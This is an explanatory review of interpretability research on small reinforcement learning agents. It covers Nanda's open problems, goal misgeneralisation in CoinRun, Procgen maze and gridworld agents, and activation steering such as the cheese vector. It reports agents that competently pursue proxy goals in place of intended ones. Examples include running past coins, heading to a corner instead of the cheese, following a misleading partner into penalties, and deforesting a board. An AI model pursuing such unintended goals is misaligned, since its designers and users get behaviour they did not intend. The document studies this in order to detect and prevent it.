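# Interpreting small reinforcement learning agents in gridworlds and mazes

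## The open problems and the agents they concern

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and occasionally receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The agent's policy is the function that turns its observations into probabilities of actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network. Its rules are learned in training, not written by hand, and are spread over thousands or millions of numbers called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those rules by studying the trained network's internal parts.

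Some of these agents are small enough to study whole. They move through mazes or gridworlds, which are boards of squares with a few objects on them. An observer can see which moves would be good and when an agent heads somewhere its designers never intended. In the winter of 2022–23 Neel Nanda, who works mainly on language models, published a list of open problems in reverse-engineering agents trained by reinforcement learning, *200 COP in MI* (short for "concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability"). Since then, researchers have steered a maze agent by editing its internals and have partly reconstructed how a puzzle-playing agent plans, but the two gridworld agents that Nanda suggested as a starting point remain unexplained.

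### How the agents work and how researchers open them

Most of these agents learned by a policy gradient method. The agent plays for a while, and the training algorithm then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) does this while limiting how far any one update can shift the policy. The expectation comes from a critic, which PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate how much reward is still to come. The policy is called the actor.

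The networks are mostly convolutional, a design that suits images. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 × 3, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The sums from one filter form a grid called a channel, whose top-right corner mostly reflects the top-right corner of the image. Each number in the grid is an activation, which, unlike a weight, changes with every input. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) concentrated on one layer about halfway through their network, with 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. Because channels keep the layout of the image, a researcher can print one as a picture and look for activations that mark where the cheese is.

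Pictures can mislead, so researchers also change the network's activations directly. In an ablation, they set some activations to zero and watch which behaviour breaks. But if the network rarely produces zero there, the damage may come as much from the unusual value as from the lost information. Resampling reduces this problem by using activations from another input. Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in chosen channels with those from its run on another. If those channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should redirect the agent when it is not.

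A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given fact, such as whether there is a wall to the left, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) says that researchers therefore usually find a feature in the activations, edit it, and check whether the agent acts as if the world had changed.

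### Nanda's questions and his list

Nanda said that reinforcement learning was not his area and that these were "fairly uninformed takes". He asked three basic questions. The first was whether an agent models its environment or is "a big bundle of learned heuristics". The second was whether it reasons about its future actions and, if so, what the circuit would look like (a circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together do one job). The third was whether it contains a representation of a goal that someone could locate. A yes to one of these does not settle the others. For example, a network could represent precisely where the cheese is without doing any planning, and use that information only to step towards the cheese when it is nearby.

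To make the problem easier, he advised choosing a task with discrete states and actions, in which the current state contains everything the agent needs to know. He suggested training the smallest network that can do the task, though the task should be less trivial than Cartpole, the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a cart. He then recommended finding two nearly identical inputs on which the agent acts differently. Most of the network's computation will be the same for both, which makes the part responsible for the different actions easier to find. The "cheese vector" later used to steer the maze agent came from such a pair, the same maze with and without its cheese.

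Even with these precautions, Nanda expected such agents to be harder to reverse-engineer than other networks. He worried most about training. A language model learns from fixed text, but the value of an agent's action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, which keeps changing as it learns. He also guessed, with low confidence, that small transformers (the architecture behind language models) would be easier to reverse-engineer than convolutional networks. The two successes so far, the maze agent and the puzzle-playing agent, are both convolutional.

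Nine of his problems concern small agents in gridworlds, mazes and similar games. The letters are his rough difficulty ratings, from A (easiest) to D (hardest).

| Problem | Task | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Interpret one of the published examples of goal misgeneralisation | B–C |
| 8.6 | As a possible start, interpret the Tree Gridworld and Monster Gridworld agents | B |
| 8.7 | Build on earlier interpretability work on the game CoinRun to predict an agent's misgeneralisation | C |
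| 8.8 | Apply techniques for finding circuits in transformers to a decision transformer | B–C |
| 8.14 | Train and interpret a small agent of a type that may have learned to plan | C |
| 8.15 | Interpret a small policy-gradient agent on a gridworld task | B |
| 8.18 | Interpret an agent that learned by Q-learning instead | B–D |
| 8.19 | Train a second network to copy an agent, reverse-engineer the copy, and look for its circuits in the original | B–D |
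| 8.20 | Extend an understanding of the finished agent to its course of training | B–D |

*RL interpretability*, a later online index of the same problems, numbers some of them differently. It gives a separate number to an exercise that Nanda filed under 8.8, so its later numbers are one higher than his. The planning agents are 8.15 in the index, and the gridworld task is 8.16.

A decision transformer (8.8) learns to continue records of play. The user specifies how much reward the rest of the game should bring, the "reward-to-go", and the model produces actions to match. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) took up this problem in MiniGrid, a set of gridworlds in which an agent turns, walks and picks up objects such as keys. Problem 8.14 goes back to work by Guez and colleagues, who trained agents that had no simulator of their environment to consult and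 reported signs that the agents had learned to plan anyway. The later research on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, built on that work. In Q-learning (8.18), a network estimates the future reward from each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

The copying exercise in 8.19 is based on Nanda's guess that reinforcement learning leaves behind "vestigial organs", circuits that helped early in training and later became obsolete. He suspected that a network trained only to imitate the finished agent would lack these circuits and so be easier to interpret. But the copy could match the agent's outputs through a different computation, so the problem includes going back to check the original agent.

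### Goal misgeneralisation

Problems 8.5 to 8.7 all depend on the notion of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to an agent that still acts capably in conditions unlike those of its training, but earns little reward because it appears to be optimising something else. This can happen when a proxy is correlated with the reward throughout training but not afterwards. The training must also be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it may just memorise sequences of moves that fail in a new level.

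Goal misgeneralisation is different from a loss of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it competently and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralisation. It was also the worse one, since an agent that stands still scores about zero and this one scored far below that.

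Misgeneralisation is a different fault from a badly chosen reward. An agent given the wrong reward can behave badly and still score well. Langosco and colleagues point out that a misgeneralising agent scores poorly on the same reward it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explicitly raises the possibility that one system could have both faults.

Langosco and colleagues gave the loose phrase "appears to be optimising" a mathematical form. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of an agent's states and actions. The probability of τ for a goal-seeker whose goal is unknown is the sum, over all candidate rewards R, of P(τ | R) times the prior weight on R. The second probability is the corresponding sum over "devices", fixed rules that map observations to actions without reference to a goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is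 low and the first probability exceeds the second on average.

They tried this on a 20 × 20 gridworld. For paths that headed efficiently to where the goal used to be, the negative log-probability (lower means more probable) was 14.1 for goal-seekers and 30 for devices, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the paths were goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route, the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of goal-directedness was 0.07. The experimenters scripted all these paths, so the exercise validates the definition but doesn't test any trained network. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

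Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the ability. They state that their definition does not require the network to represent a goal. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore a description of behaviour, and Nanda's problem 8.5 is to find the computation behind that behaviour.

### The mouse and the coin

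The agent that has received the most attention is a mouse looking for cheese. Langosco and colleagues took the game Maze from Procgen, a suite of games that generates a new level each time, and changed where the cheese could appear. Mini and colleagues describe the resulting 15 networks. Network n trained with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right n × n region, for n from 1 to 15. (Langosco and colleagues plot region sizes up to 16.) Each network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Its input is a 64 × 64 colour image of the maze, and its five actions are moving in one of the four directions or doing nothing. Each network trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of +10 and ended the episode.

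The agent learned to go to the top-right corner when the cheese was always there during training. When Langosco and colleagues then moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and still went to the top right. Placing the cheese within a larger region during training helped, but more slowly than one might expect. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner had long stopped being a perfect guide to the cheese. Mini and colleagues used the n = 5 network for most of their work. It sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, which makes it a better subject than an agent that always does the same thing.

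CoinRun, also from Procgen, is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues replicated the failure and found that the original agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. It collected coins only when it happened to bump into them.

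Running right and running to the end wall look the same in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues tested which the agent had learned by building levels with a wall it could pass through. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The actor and critic learned different proxies even though they share most of their network, so "its goal" is ambiguous even for this simple agent. Problem 8.7 is to predict the failure from interpretability work on the network, which goes beyond such after-the-fact experiments.

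### The two gridworlds and the state of problem 8.6

The agents in problem 8.6 look easier. Shah and colleagues gave both of them a full view of the board, encoded as on–off grids, and only two convolutional layers with 16 channels each. Nanda called the networks tiny, but they may not be, because the published description does not make clear whether they keep the 256-unit recurrent layer, a form of memory, that the same team used for CoinRun. If that layer took its input directly from a 14 × 14 grid of 16 channels, it would have about 3.5 million weights, as many as the whole maze network.

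Monster Gridworld is a 14 × 14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets +1 for an apple, nothing for a shield and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield when it collides, it loses the shield instead of the point, and the monster disappears. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent cannot rely on outrunning them. Shah and colleagues trained one set of agents on 25-step episodes and then ran them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. After the monsters had gone, these agents kept gathering useless shields and collected fewer apples as a result. Their behaviour fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only under threat. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

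In Tree Gridworld, a 10 × 10 board with at most ten trees, the agent earns +1 for each tree it chops. Trees grow back faster when more are standing. With n trees left, the chance of a new one at each step is 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11, which is about 22% for five trees and 9% for one. With none left, it is one in a million. The best policy is therefore to hold back when trees are scarce. The agent learns continually, and the board never resets. The agent got better at chopping, destroyed nearly all the trees, spent a long time with almost no reward, and eventually learned to hold back. Shah and colleagues argue that at the first peak of reward the agent had the misgeneralised goal of chopping as fast as possible, when the intended goal was to chop sustainably.

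This example is more debatable than the others, because the agent had little experience of scarcity at that point and could equally be called half-trained. The finished network has the right policy, so anyone who wants to study the wrong one needs a copy saved around the moment of deforestation. This makes the "B" problem 8.6 partly a case of problem 8.20, the study of agents during training.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reverse-engineering of either agent. The nearest attempt is a course project by Amy Andrews (2024), *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*. Andrews confirmed with the original team that the environment had no public code, and rebuilt it from the description in the paper. The new version draws the board in Procgen's pixel graphics and trains with PPO, whereas the original used on–off grids and V-MPO. A short training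 run worked, but Andrews had yet to reproduce the misgeneralisation and hoped to interpret the agent after that.

The lack of code probably explains much of the neglect. Langosco and colleagues released their code, and the maze networks have attracted several studies. Besides Mini and colleagues' work, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examines a maze-trained network that tends to move toward the top right, and *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* traces the failure to channels in the last convolutional layer. In simple gridworlds, researchers can avoid reverse-engineering by training a policy that is readable from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a decision tree, a series of if–then tests, on a board where the goal is always in the top-right corner. Reading the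 tree shows that it solves that one board and has not learned to seek the goal.

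## What behaviour shows about the goals agents learn

### The mouse at the decision square

Mini and colleagues tested how well features of a maze predict whether the n = 5 network will take the mouse to the cheese or towards the top-right corner. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and dropped those with cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239 runs.

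They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict whether the mouse reaches the cheese. From eleven candidate features they chose three: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. All three weights were negative, so the mouse is less likely to go for the cheese when these distances are greater. The regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

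Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the regression accounted for the number of steps. This is surprising because training discounts a reward by the number of steps needed to reach it, so the best policy would depend only on path length. If cheese lies just across a wall but thirty steps away on foot, only the thirty steps should matter. The mouse also does not need to be close to the cheese to see it, since the network receives an image of the whole maze at every step. Mini and colleagues concluded that visual closeness to the cheese activates the pursuit of it.

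The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, whereas leaving out the distance from cheese to corner lowers it to 75.9%. The two distances from the decision square are also strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The straight-line weight is −0.516 in the regression on three distances but +0.523 in a regression on six, although Mini and colleagues write that its sign never flipped. When they repeated the three-distance regression on the thirteen networks from n = 3 to n = 15, the other two weights were negative in every network, but the straight-line weight was zero in three and positive in one.

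An earlier forum write-up by Mini and colleagues used four features and gave slightly different figures, 83.3% against 69.1%. The fourth feature was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner. Its weight meant that a greater distance raised the predicted chance of the mouse choosing the cheese. They had expected the opposite, because the mouse had always found its cheese near the corner in training, and they said they were confused. In the later paper, this feature alone did slightly worse than always guessing "cheese", and they left it out.

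Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". They mean that it can navigate competently to at least two kinds of destination and that the maze, not just chance, influences which one it heads for. Predicting the destination from the three distances avoids a little over a third of the errors that come from always making the same guess, so much of the choice remains unexplained. The cheese and the corner are also not the only outcomes, since in some mazes the mouse goes to neither.

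### Predicting preferences from training history

The mouse has only one training history, so its choices cannot show what a different history would have produced. Brown and Young (2026) varied the history in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents move through 8 × 8 mazes towards a goal object that is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Reaching the object gives a reward of +1, and every other step gives −0.1. They trained one agent on each of the twelve objects, then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second goal, which was red or black. This gave 108 agents, 96 of them trained in two stages.

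The tests placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, across 100 episodes. Adding a new colour, green, and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which form 276 pairs.

Nothing in the training forces an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects to fit together. It could favour A over B, B over C and C over A. To test for this, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that

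P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The agent should then choose A over B 73% of the time, because σ(1) = 0.73, and B over C equally often. Its choice between A and C follows from the same scores: σ(2) = 0.88, so it should choose A 88% of the time. Twenty-four scores replace 276 separate probabilities, and no set of scores can describe an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the remainder. Leaving out near-ties, they picked the object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. (This is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, many of which trained with a second object in the maze that had no effect on reward.)

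Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, and the cross had the most influence. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red objects, but one trained on a red diamond mainly went for red objects. Black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on red crosses valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

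Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network, which has 4.8 million weights, with a toy learner that has ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. The toy learner then goes through the same sequence of goals:

1. All ten numbers, written together as w, start at the same value. An object's value is v = φ · Sw. Here φ marks the object's colour and shape, and the matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others.
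2. If the object is alone in the maze, the toy learner reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v). A second object adds its own e^v to the denominator.
3. In each training stage, the simulation adjusts w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases p + τh(p) for that stage's goal. The entropy h(p) is largest when p is one half, so this term stops the toy learner from becoming perfectly reliable. With no second object, the adjustments die away as v approaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is about 0.70, which puts v at about 1.43 and p at about 81%.
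4. The next stage starts from the values of w that the previous stage left behind. The final values give a prediction for every pair of objects.

A simplified case shows why early goals persist. All features start at zero, learn equally fast and don't affect each other, and each stage of training continues until its goal is worth 1.4. After training on a red diamond, "red" and "diamond" are worth 0.7 each. A red cross is already worth 0.7 because it is red, so a second stage on red crosses adds only another 0.7, split equally between "red" and "cross". "Red" ends at 1.05 and "cross" at 0.35, while "diamond" stays at 0.7 because the second stage doesn't change it. If the learner had trained only on red crosses, "cross" would be worth 0.7.

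Brown and Young fitted the 57 numbers in S, τ and the starting value once for all 298 agents. They measured the error as the divergence between the predicted and observed shares of the three outcomes (the first object, the second or neither), where zero is a perfect match.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 |
| Toy learner that sees only the last training stage | 0.204 |
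| Toy learner that sees all stages but not their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

The last row is the lowest error that any set of scores could achieve, and calculating it requires watching the agent. Latent policy gradients closes most of the gap between guessing and that limit using only the training history. Its error was barely higher, at 0.153, on training histories that Brown and Young held out of the fit. The method picked the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut pairs, or 79% in a version of the test that excludes episodes where the agent reached neither object. The small difference between the third and fourth rows is odd, because the order of the stages visibly mattered for agents whose two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet capture that effect properly.

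### The same training with a different seed

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the random draws in training. An earlier experiment suggests that the choice of seed matters. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape, the reverse of Brown and Young's usual finding. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the result in a simpler 5 × 5 maze and trained over 1,000 agents to find the cause.

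In one experiment, 100 agents were trained on the yellow line, differing only in their random seed. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, as before. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Agents with either preference mostly navigated well.

The explanation seems to be that the network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either one. A green line looks just like the yellow line from training in the green grid, so an agent that relies on this grid should go to the line. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot pick out the green line that way, but it can still see the gem. Nothing in training favours either grid, so the seed determines which one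 an agent relies on.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures, agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines. An agent's choice between those lines helped predict whether it would prefer a yellow gem to a red line, but accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents, so something besides colour channels also influenced their preferences. A few agents had even more unusual preferences. Of 512 trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

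Brown and Young used only one seed per training history, so their explanations of individual agents are less reliable than their averages. They argue that having so many similar histories partly makes up for this, and the accuracy of their predictions on held-out histories supports the argument. If seeds had determined most of the preferences, nobody could have predicted them from the history alone. Some of the remaining error may still come from the seed, and measuring how much would require training on the same history with several seeds.

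### Choosing the training levels

Developers can control which levels an agent trains on more easily than they can control the effect of the random seed. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied whether choosing better training levels prevents misgeneralisation. In their game Cheese in the Corner, a mouse earns +1 for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Levels with the cheese elsewhere usually separate the intended goal of reaching the cheese from the proxy goal of going to the corner, and they call these "distinguishing levels".

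Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed mixture and maximises average reward. If one level in a thousand is distinguishing and rewards run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct this behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore looked at regret, the difference between the reward a policy gets and the most that any policy could get. Minimax-regret training minimises regret on whichever levels are worst for the current policy, which for a mouse that ignores cheese are the distinguishing levels. The team proved that a policy within ε of the best possible minimax regret falls at most ε short of the optimum on any mixture of levels from the same game.

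In practice an automated adversary searches for the bad levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods. The simpler one, PLR⊥, keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret, and alternates between estimating the policy's regret on new levels and training the policy on stored ones. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and tests the results. The usual estimate of regret is the highest reward the agent has got on the level minus its recent average there. For comparison, they also ran versions that computed the best possible reward exactly.

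With ordinary training on Cheese in the Corner, agents misgeneralised until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. Every minimax-regret method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret avoided misgeneralisation in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The improvement was also gradual within a single maze, where agents trained with better methods or more distinguishing levels reached the cheese in a larger share of the positions tested.

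The methods fail when the adversary cannot find distinguishing levels. PLR⊥ can only replay levels it has drawn, so it benefits little from very rare ones and not at all from those that never occur. ACCEL can avoid this problem if its edits can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but in the main experiments they could not. Poor estimates of regret are another problem. In Keys and Chests, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, agents rarely achieved a high reward by chance on distinguishing levels. The adversary therefore underestimated the reward possible on those levels, and ACCEL with the usual regret estimate did worse than ordinary training. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct on rare levels, where a designer is least likely to have checked it.

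### Stages of training

An agent's preferences also depend on when its training stops, so Nanda's problem 8.20, on the course of training, is relevant here. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why training should go through distinct stages and a way to detect them.

The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures the complexity of a policy. A policy is simple in this sense if many small random changes to the network's weights leave it performing nearly as well. More exactly, the volume of nearby weight settings whose regret is within ε of the original's shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets small. A high λ means that good performance depends on getting many aspects of the weights right.

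The theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which gives a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, this learner favours the region of settings with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n,

where G is the regret. The first term grows faster, so low regret wins eventually, but a simple policy can be ahead for a long time. Take two policies whose regrets differ by 0.1 and whose coefficients differ by 100. The learner switches to the better and more complex one when n / log n = 100 / 0.1 = 1,000, which is after about 9,100 episodes. Elliott and colleagues predict that ordinary training will behave similarly, with long plateaus, sudden drops in regret, and a rise in λ at each drop. Nobody has proved that gradient descent follows the Bayesian learner, so this prediction has to be tested by experiment.

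They tested it on an 11 × 11 version of the cheese game with no inner walls. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. There are only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly. The agent typically went through three phases. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it still moved only up and left, but passed through the cheese when it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the mean estimate of λ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose rapidly at the transitions.

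This matches the prediction, although Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, the agent skipped the middle phase. The theorem also depends on an assumption that holds in deterministic games but not in Tree Gridworld, where trees regrow at random and a lucky run can earn more than the best expected reward.

For problem 8.20, the coefficient λ shows when to save copies of a network for closer study. An agent whose training stopped in the second phase would be a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, because it heads for the top left and misses any cheese below it or to its right. But λ is a single number for the whole network and does not identify the circuit that changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest estimating it for separate layers, which might narrow the search.

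### Different mechanisms, same choices

During the third phase of that experiment, λ slowly fell while the policy barely changed. Gradient descent was apparently finding simpler ways to produce the same behaviour. In their January version, Elliott and colleagues also estimated λ using only states with the cheese in the corner, where second-phase and third-phase agents do equally well. The means were still far apart, at 103 and 246, though individual third-phase runs varied widely.

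The same difficulty applies to any description that researchers fit to behaviour. Brown and Young's ten numbers predict many of an agent's choices, but its network need not store a value for "red". The mouse's choices at decision squares could also come from more than one mechanism. The network could have one circuit that steers the mouse towards cheese and another that steers it towards the corner, with the layout of the maze determining which prevails. Or it could have a single circuit that rates each direction and adds a bonus when cheese is close. If the circuits are separate, the mouse should still travel competently to the corner after the cheese circuit is disabled.

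## Editing the activations of maze agents

### CoinRun and problem 8.7

The first edits of this kind were made to a CoinRun agent. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found directions in one layer's activations that responded to particular objects, then changed the next layer's weights to block one of these signals. Each direction lay almost entirely in one channel, so the edit roughly amounted to blocking that channel. With the buzzsaw signal blocked, the agent died on buzzsaws in 12.76% of 10,000 levels, up from 0.37%, and failed no more often for other reasons. The unedited agent failed on 32.20% of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

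The article contains only a hint for problem 8.7, predicting the CoinRun agent's misgeneralisation. Hilton and colleagues noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the critic could divide credit between them in many ways. But they also found a coin signal that raised the critic's estimate, and a background shape that the network misclassified as a coin briefly raised it from 95% to 98%. From these results alone, someone might well have predicted that the agent would pursue coins.

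Nobody appears to have solved the problem since. The index *RL interpretability* lists no work on it, but its only progress note dates from April 2023. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) tackles the failure by continuing to train the agent on the test levels without reward information. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares what five CoinRun agents with different learning methods attend to.

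### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues left the mouse's weights alone and edited its activations as it ran. They put the mouse at its starting square in the bottom-left corner and ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese. Each time they recorded the 32,768 activations of the layer about halfway through the network. The cheese vector is the difference:

v = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

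For the rest of the maze, they replaced the activations A at that layer with

A′ = A + αv

and let the network finish its computation. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector.

Mini and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has only two activations at the layer. At the start square, these are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, so v = (1, 1). Subtracting v from the activations with cheese gives (0, 2), the same activations the network computes without cheese. Later layers receive only these activations, so the mouse must act as if the cheese were gone, and the edit is trivial at the start square.

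Subtracting the same vector is not guaranteed to hide the cheese once the mouse has moved. Suppose the activations are now (4, 5). Subtracting the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 4), but removing the cheese from the maze might have given (2, 5). The edit hides the cheese perfectly only if the amount the cheese adds to each activation doesn't depend on where the mouse is.

The network's design makes this partly true. Convolutions combine nearby positions, so an activation halfway through the network depends on only part of the maze. If that part contains the cheese but not the mouse, moving the mouse to another position outside it doesn't change the activation. The edit's success is therefore more informative when the mouse is near the cheese.

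Mini and colleagues tested the vector in 100 mazes by measuring the probability that the mouse would move towards the cheese at the decision square. Subtracting the vector greatly reduced this probability, but adding it had no effect. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the vector does more than disrupt the network. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place.

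Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. This would explain why the vector doesn't transfer to mazes with the cheese elsewhere. It would also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese. In some mazes the edited network behaved as the original did without cheese, but in a few it behaved differently, so the explanation is only approximately right.

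With the cheese vector subtracted, the mouse mostly headed for the top-right region, as it should if it has separate circuits for the cheese and the corner. But a single circuit would do the same if it could not detect any cheese, so the experiment does not show whether the mouse has one circuit or two.

### The top-right vector

Mini and colleagues made a second vector to attract the mouse to the top-right corner. They altered a maze so that the mouse could reach a point higher up in the top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered one. (The paper's appendix gives this order, but a formula in the main text reverses it.) Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. The vector often worked in other mazes, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced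 both effects at once.

They suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower it. A simpler possibility is that the vector encodes the presence of an open path to the extreme corner. The original maze has no such path, so there would be nothing to subtract. On this reading, both vectors work when they make the activations resemble those of a maze that could exist.

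### Eleven channels and a single activation

The cheese vector changes thousands of activations. Grietzer looked through the channels it affected and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese and had no other obvious effect. Mini and colleagues found by eye that eleven of the 128 channels tracked the cheese's location.

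They tested these channels by replacing their activations with activations from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, information about the cheese's position.

A broader test gave weaker results. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes. Resampling the eleven channels changed the probabilities by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it in a random place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. So even with the cheese in the same place, resampling the "cheese" channels changed the mouse's action probabilities more than resampling random ones did. Mini and colleagues suggest that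 they may have picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour in general. The average also doesn't show whether the probabilities changed a lot at a few important squares or a little at many.

Next, the researchers tried to redirect the mouse to a chosen square by setting the activation at the corresponding position in channel 55 to +5.5. They left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the chosen square and ignored the cheese. Redirecting it was easiest when the square was near its usual route to the top-right corner. For the largest mazes, one team member estimated offhand that editing about eleven activations would get the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

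To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path to each target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

With the cheese removed from 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These are average probabilities of following the path at each step, not rates of reaching the target. On a path of 20 steps, a mean of 0.647 per step gives the mouse about a one in 6,000 chance of following the path without deviating, though it might still arrive after a detour.

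The paper gives only a heatmap for the unedited network, with no average to compare with the 0.647. Even without the edit, the mouse tends to pass through squares on the way to the corner, so the edit accounts for only part of that figure. The paper does report that, on average, retargeting raised the figure at every distance from the usual route.

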